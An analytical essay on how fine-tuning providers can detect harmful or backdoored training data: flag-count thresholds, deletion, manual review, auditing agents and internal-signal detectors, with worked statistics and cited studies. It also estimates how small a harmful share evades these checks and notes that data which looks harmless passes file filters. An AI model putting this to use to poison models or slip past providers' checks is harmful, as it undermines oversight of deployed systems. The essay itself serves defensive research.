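If a few dozen harmful examples can damage a model regardless of file size, an attacker would do better to submit a file the provider will accept than one that is one-tenth harmful. The amount of harmful data such a file can hold depends on how often the provider's classifier catches harmful examples, how often it raises false alarms, and how the provider responds to flags.

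An attacker can usually keep openly harmful examples below the detection threshold only if they make up less than 2% or 3% of the file. Counting flags doesn't limit the number of harmful examples that a classifier fails to recognise, so the provider also has to examine the trained model.

### Counting flags

A file's expected number of flags is its size n times the flag rate. With t for the classifier's detection rate and f for its false positive rate (r and q in the earlier formula, where f was the flag rate), that is

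n(p·t + (1 − p)·f)

A classifier that detects 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 50 examples in a clean file of 5,000. If its mistakes are independent, the standard deviation of that count is √(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 7. If ten of the 5,000 examples were harmful, the classifier would flag about 59, 9 of them correctly. If a hundred were harmful, it would flag about 139.

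No clean file would plausibly reach 139 flags, but about one in nine would reach 59. A provider willing to reject 1% of clean files could reject any file with more than 67 flags, but it would then catch a file with ten harmful examples only about 11% of the time.

| File size (n) | False flags in a clean file | Highest number of flags allowed | Harmful examples needed for a 95% chance of rejection | Harmful share |
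|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 2.4% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 67 | 33 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 552 | 100 | 0.2% |

The number of harmful examples needed for reliable detection grows roughly with the square root of the file size, so a limit on total flags can miss more harmful examples in a large file than in a small one. This is a problem if damage depends mainly on the number of harmful examples.

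The table also wrongly assumes that the false positive rate is the same for every customer. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.4% of harmless clinical questions and ShieldGemma flagged 1.3%. In a file of 5,000 such questions, those rates would produce 320 and 65 false flags. With a limit of 67 flags, a provider using Llama Guard would reject practically every medical file of that size. OpenAI's classifier flagged almost none of the harmless questions, but it blocked only 46% of the harmful ones.

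Suppose the false positive rate averages 1% but varies between customers with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The number of flags in clean files of 5,000 examples would then have a standard deviation of about 26 instead of 7. To keep rejecting only 1% of clean files, the provider would have to raise its limit to about 110 flags. A file would need about 116 harmful examples, or 2.3%, for a 95% chance of rejection. The provider could do better by setting a separate limit for each subject, if it had enough clean files to estimate each subject's usual flag rate.

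### How good the classifiers are

A detection rate of 90% is realistic for openly harmful text. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 moderation systems from 17 developers. The best systems caught 94% to 96% of the harmful answers in a set of 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless question-and-answer pairs. The table applies three systems' rates to a file of 5,000 examples. The rates for OpenAI's model come from a similar test on requests alone.

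| System | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flags, clean file | Flags, 10 harmful | Flags, 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 74.1% | 2.3% | 115 | 122 | 187 |
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 345 | 354 | 434 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.6% | 0.2% | 10 | 19 | 104 |

A low false positive rate matters more than a high detection rate when using the total number of flags to detect a few harmful examples. Ministral catches slightly more of them than gpt-oss-120b, but they add only nine or ten flags to 345 false ones, and the false count has a standard deviation of about 18. For gpt-oss-120b, which raises fewer false flags, the same increase is nearly three standard deviations.

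A provider shouldn't count on a false positive rate of 0.2%, though. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, which real files contain. They also used only 300 harmless pairs, and a system that flags none of 300 could still have a true rate of 1.3%, or 65 false flags in 5,000.

Detection rates can be much lower on other material. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, ran five classifiers on 1,500 harmful questions from BeaverTails. GPT-4o caught the most, with 1,108 (74%), followed by WildGuard with 1,075, Llama Guard 2 with 860, ShieldGemma with 771 and OpenAI's moderation model with 602 (40%).

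### Deleting examples instead of rejecting files

A provider can also delete each flagged example and train on the rest. In the file with ten harmful examples, deleting the 59 flagged lines would remove nine of the ten on average, along with about 1% of the customer's harmless data, even though the total number of flags was nearly useless as evidence.

After deletion, the harmful share is

p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

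The same classifier reduces a file's harmful share from 10% to 1.1% before training, or from 1% to 0.1%. At GPT-4o's detection rate of 74%, the 10% share would fall to 2.8%.

Harmful examples that a filter misses can still do harm. Yang and colleagues took the 392 harmful questions that GPT-4o had missed, with their answers, and added them to five ordinary datasets. They then fine-tuned five models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on each dataset. On average, the models gave harmful answers to about 5% of test questions after training on clean data, 57% after training with all 1,500 harmful pairs added, and 31% after training with only the 392 added. Filtering removed about three quarters of the harmful pairs but prevented only about half of the increase in harmful answers.

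The largest of these datasets has 77,577 examples of database queries, so the 392 pairs made up 0.5% of the combined file. They still raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from zero to 27.6%.

Deletion also hurts honest customers. Someone training a model to recognise abuse would get a worse model and might not know why unless the provider disclosed the deleted lines. Disclosing them would help attackers too.

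### Reading a sample by hand

A provider whose privacy terms allow it could have someone read part of each file. If the reviewer picks m examples at random and recognises every harmful one, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If 2% of a file's examples are harmful, a reviewer who reads 150 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful example. If 0.1% are harmful, reading 300 gives only a 26% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires reading about 3/p examples, where p is the harmful share. That is 30 examples at a share of 10% and 3,000 at 0.1%. A small file requires somewhat fewer, because the reviewer never reads the same line twice.

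An attacker can make random review much less effective by adding clean data. If a file contains 50 harmful examples, a reviewer who reads 150 random lines would almost certainly find at least one when the file has 500 lines. The chance falls to 78% at 5,000 lines and 14% at 50,000.

Reading flagged lines is far more efficient than reading lines at random. In the earlier file of 5,000 with ten harmful examples, about 9 of the 59 flagged lines are harmful. Someone who reads 20 of the flagged lines has a 98% chance of finding at least one harmful example, compared with 4% for 20 lines chosen at random. So when a flag total is too ambiguous to justify rejecting a file, a provider could read some of the flagged lines.

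Both kinds of review depend on the reviewer recognising the harm, which is difficult when the answers are only subtly wrong.

### When every example looks harmless

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (2025), by Davies and Winsor of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues, shows that a dataset can train harmful behavior even when each example looks harmless. The expected number of flags for such a file is the same as for a clean one, so lowering the number of flags allowed only rejects more of the honest customers.

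*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini, October 2025) tests an alternative in which an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, investigates the whole fine-tuning job. The agent can read the training file, get another model to summarise all of it, question the original and fine-tuned models, run a safety benchmark and write code. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

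The team fine-tuned OpenAI models on eight attacks from earlier research and five benign datasets, then had an agent audit each one 20 times with each set of tools. With all the tools, the agent detected attacks 56.2% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%, and it caught each of the eight at least once.

One of the attacks hid ten bad examples among 990 from HelpSteer, the dataset in which OpenAI's classifier flagged 10.75% of the examples. The classifier flagged none of the ten, so deleting every flagged example would have removed about 106 harmless ones and left all the planted ones in place. The agent did better on this attack when it had summaries of the whole file, because it was otherwise unlikely to come across the ten examples.

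The 56.2% figure is uncertain because the false positive rate comes from only 100 audits of benign models. At that sample size, a 1% rate is a single false alarm. The table shows how much the results depend on that one audit.

| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
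| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file, both models and a benchmark it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the last three set-ups detect almost the same share of attacks. At 1%, their detection rates range from 4.2% to 56.2%, mostly because one or two benign models happened to score very high. Repeating the audit helps. When another agent reviewed ten separate audits and ran some checks of its own, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit using the same tools.

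Some of the false alarms were partly right, because the agent had noticed that fine-tuning on Alpaca and on Kashmiri text slightly weakened the models' refusals. It also gave high scores to a model trained on protein data, which it mistook for false medical information. A provider might want to know about the weakened refusals, but it shouldn't treat the customers who submitted that data as attackers.

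A simple audit cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself, so price is not a major obstacle. Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model by late 2026, and a current one would probably detect more. But attackers can improve too. The team tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Detection rates also depend on which attacks are tested. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that audit success varied greatly with the training method. Models trained on demonstrations, which are what a fine-tuning file usually contains, were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing the behaviour.

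*Introspection Adapters* (2026) gives a model extra weights that make it describe what it has learned. In nine models with covert harmful training, 7% to 28% of direct answers revealed the hidden behaviour. An auditor would therefore have to ask many times and work out which answers to believe.

### Why most alarms would be false

When attackers are rare, most alarms about whole jobs can be false, just as most flags on individual examples can be wrong when harmful examples are rare. Suppose one job in 1,000 is hostile and the auditing agent performs as measured. In 100,000 jobs, it would catch 56 of the 100 hostile ones and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be real.

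In general, if π is the proportion of jobs that are hostile, the share of alarms that are real is

π·t / [π·t + (1 − π)·f]

where t and f now refer to whole jobs instead of single examples.

| Hostile jobs | Alarms that are real | False alarms for each attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.3% | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 178 |

The base-rate fallacy is interpreting an alarm without considering how rare the thing being detected is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel for this fallacy. Common summaries of a detector's accuracy make the mistake easy. One is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12 false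 alarms for every real one when 2% of cases were attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, just 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of harmless cases chosen to be difficult. For a fine-tuning service, the difficult cases would be legitimate files about medicine, politics or computer security. A provider that receives many such files would have more false alarms than the detector's average rate suggests.

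If one job in 1,000 is hostile, the agent's false positive rate would have to be about 0.06% for half of its alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 5,000 audits of clean jobs without a false alarm. Each audit would have to cover a different job, because repeated audits of one file tend to go wrong in the same way.

A provider can tolerate a low proportion of true alarms if an alarm only leads to another check. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 76% of the jobs that failed both would be hostile. But only 32% of attacks would fail both, and in practice the two checks would make some of the same mistakes.

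### Signals inside the model

A provider that hosts the model can also look at its internal numbers. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, argues that harmful training shows up there before it affects the model's answers. The method gives the original and fine-tuned models the same 10 to 30 prompts and records the internal state of each at a middle layer. It then takes the difference, breaks it into features with a sparse autoencoder, and removes those that mostly reflect writing style. The score for a prompt x is the squared size of what remains:

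S(x) = ‖Δĥ(x)‖²

The provider flags the model if its average score is well above the usual score for clean fine-tuning. Nobody has to label any harmful examples, and the models don't have to write any answers.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into ordinary medical data at shares from 1% to 20%. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score separated contaminated from clean models almost perfectly at every share, with an AUROC of 1.000. A comparison method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' outputs detected no contamination below 7.5%. Fine-tuning on harmless legal text or random tokens didn't raise the score.

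If this held for commercial models, an attacker could include very little harmful data without being detected. But there are several reasons to doubt that the internal signal is so far ahead.

The output test used just 30 prompts and counted a signal only if more than 5% of the replies, meaning at least two, were harmful. A model that gave harmful replies 3% of the time would pass such a test about three times in four, so finding nothing at a share of 1% doesn't show that the outputs were clean.

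The 1% result also comes from the smallest model. Parekh tested the method on three others, with up to 2 billion parameters, mostly at a share of 5%. On one of them, SmolLM2, the method had an AUROC of only about 0.82.

With a small LoRA, the AUROC for the Qwen model fell to 0.815 when 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. If the scores are normally distributed, the method would detect only about a quarter of contaminated models at the suggested alarm level. The LoRA result is probably the most relevant, since commercial services often use LoRA.

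Parekh gives a formula for the lowest contamination the method can detect:

r* = Φ⁻¹(A)·σ√2 / c

Here A is the AUROC the provider wants, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and c is the rise in the score per unit of contamination. Parekh puts the limit at about 0.3% contamination for Qwen and 4.5% for SmolLM2. But with the values given for Qwen, σ = 0.59 and c ≈ 25, 0.3% contamination gives an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.95 would require 5.5% contamination.

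The formula also assumes that the score rises in proportion to the harmful share, but the gap between contaminated and clean models grew only from 3.3 standard deviations at 1% to 3.7 at 20%. The measured results at 1% may still be right, but the formula can't reliably predict what the method would detect in a larger model.

Two later studies found that outputs can be at least as informative as internal signals. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) planted 10, 30 or 50 examples among 1,000 clean ones to make a model insert particular content when it did one kind of task. Their method compares the word probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models on 141 tasks and picks the three tasks where they differ most. It then searches the fine-tuned model's answers on those tasks for recurring words or phrases that the original model never used.

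Ranking tasks by the models' outputs placed the affected task in the top three for 73 of 108 Llama models. Ranking by internal signals did so for 25 or 29, depending on the signal, and for all 108 only when the team compared the signals with those from clean fine-tuned models. Even with that comparison, a task ranked just as high after harmless training on it.

The full method identified the affected task in 45 of the 53 models where the attack worked well, and raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models. When given the affected task, it detected 15 of 36 models with 10 planted examples (1% of the file) and 25 of 36 models with 50 (4.8%). Most of the attacks it missed had a weak effect.

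Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a very small model's weights. The language model flagged 40 of 47 models with a backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When it read a summary of changes in the outputs instead, it flagged 46 of the 47. Of 48 backdoored models fine-tuned with LoRA, it flagged none from the weights and 41 from the outputs.

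These studies contradict the broader claim that no output-based method can work at such low shares, but they don't refute Parekh's measurements because they looked for different behaviours. Base rates are also a problem for all of these methods. CANARY's alarm level allows a false positive rate of up to 2.5%. At that rate, if one job in 1,000 is hostile, only about 4% of CANARY's alarms would be real even if it caught every attack.

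### What share to expect from an attacker

An attacker who uses openly harmful examples and expects the provider to count flagged examples has to keep the harmful share low. With a good classifier and a 5,000-example file, the provider would usually detect a share much above 0.7%, or above about 2% if the false positive rate varies between customers. In a file of a few hundred examples, the limit is about 2% or 3%, which is around a dozen examples.

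Defence papers use shares of harmful data well above this. Entesari and Fazlyab also tested their method at shares from 5% to 50%. Even at 5%, a file of 5,000 examples would get about 270 flags, compared with 50 for a clean file. Such a file would reach training only if the provider had no working file check. If the provider deletes flagged examples instead, a file that is 10% harmful would be about 1% to 3% harmful when training starts. Tests with openly harmful data would therefore be more realistic at shares between about 0.1% and 3%.

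That range doesn't apply to data in which each line looks harmless. Adding more of it doesn't raise the number of flags, so the attacker doesn't need to keep the share low to pass the file check. The attacker is then constrained mainly by the provider's examination of the finished model. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this examination restrains some attackers, because a stronger effect was easier to find. It restrains them much less if the behaviour appears only in situations the provider doesn't test.

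It can therefore be realistic for harmful examples to make up 10% or more of a fine-tuning set if the attacker disguises them, but not if they are openly harmful, like those in most defence papers.
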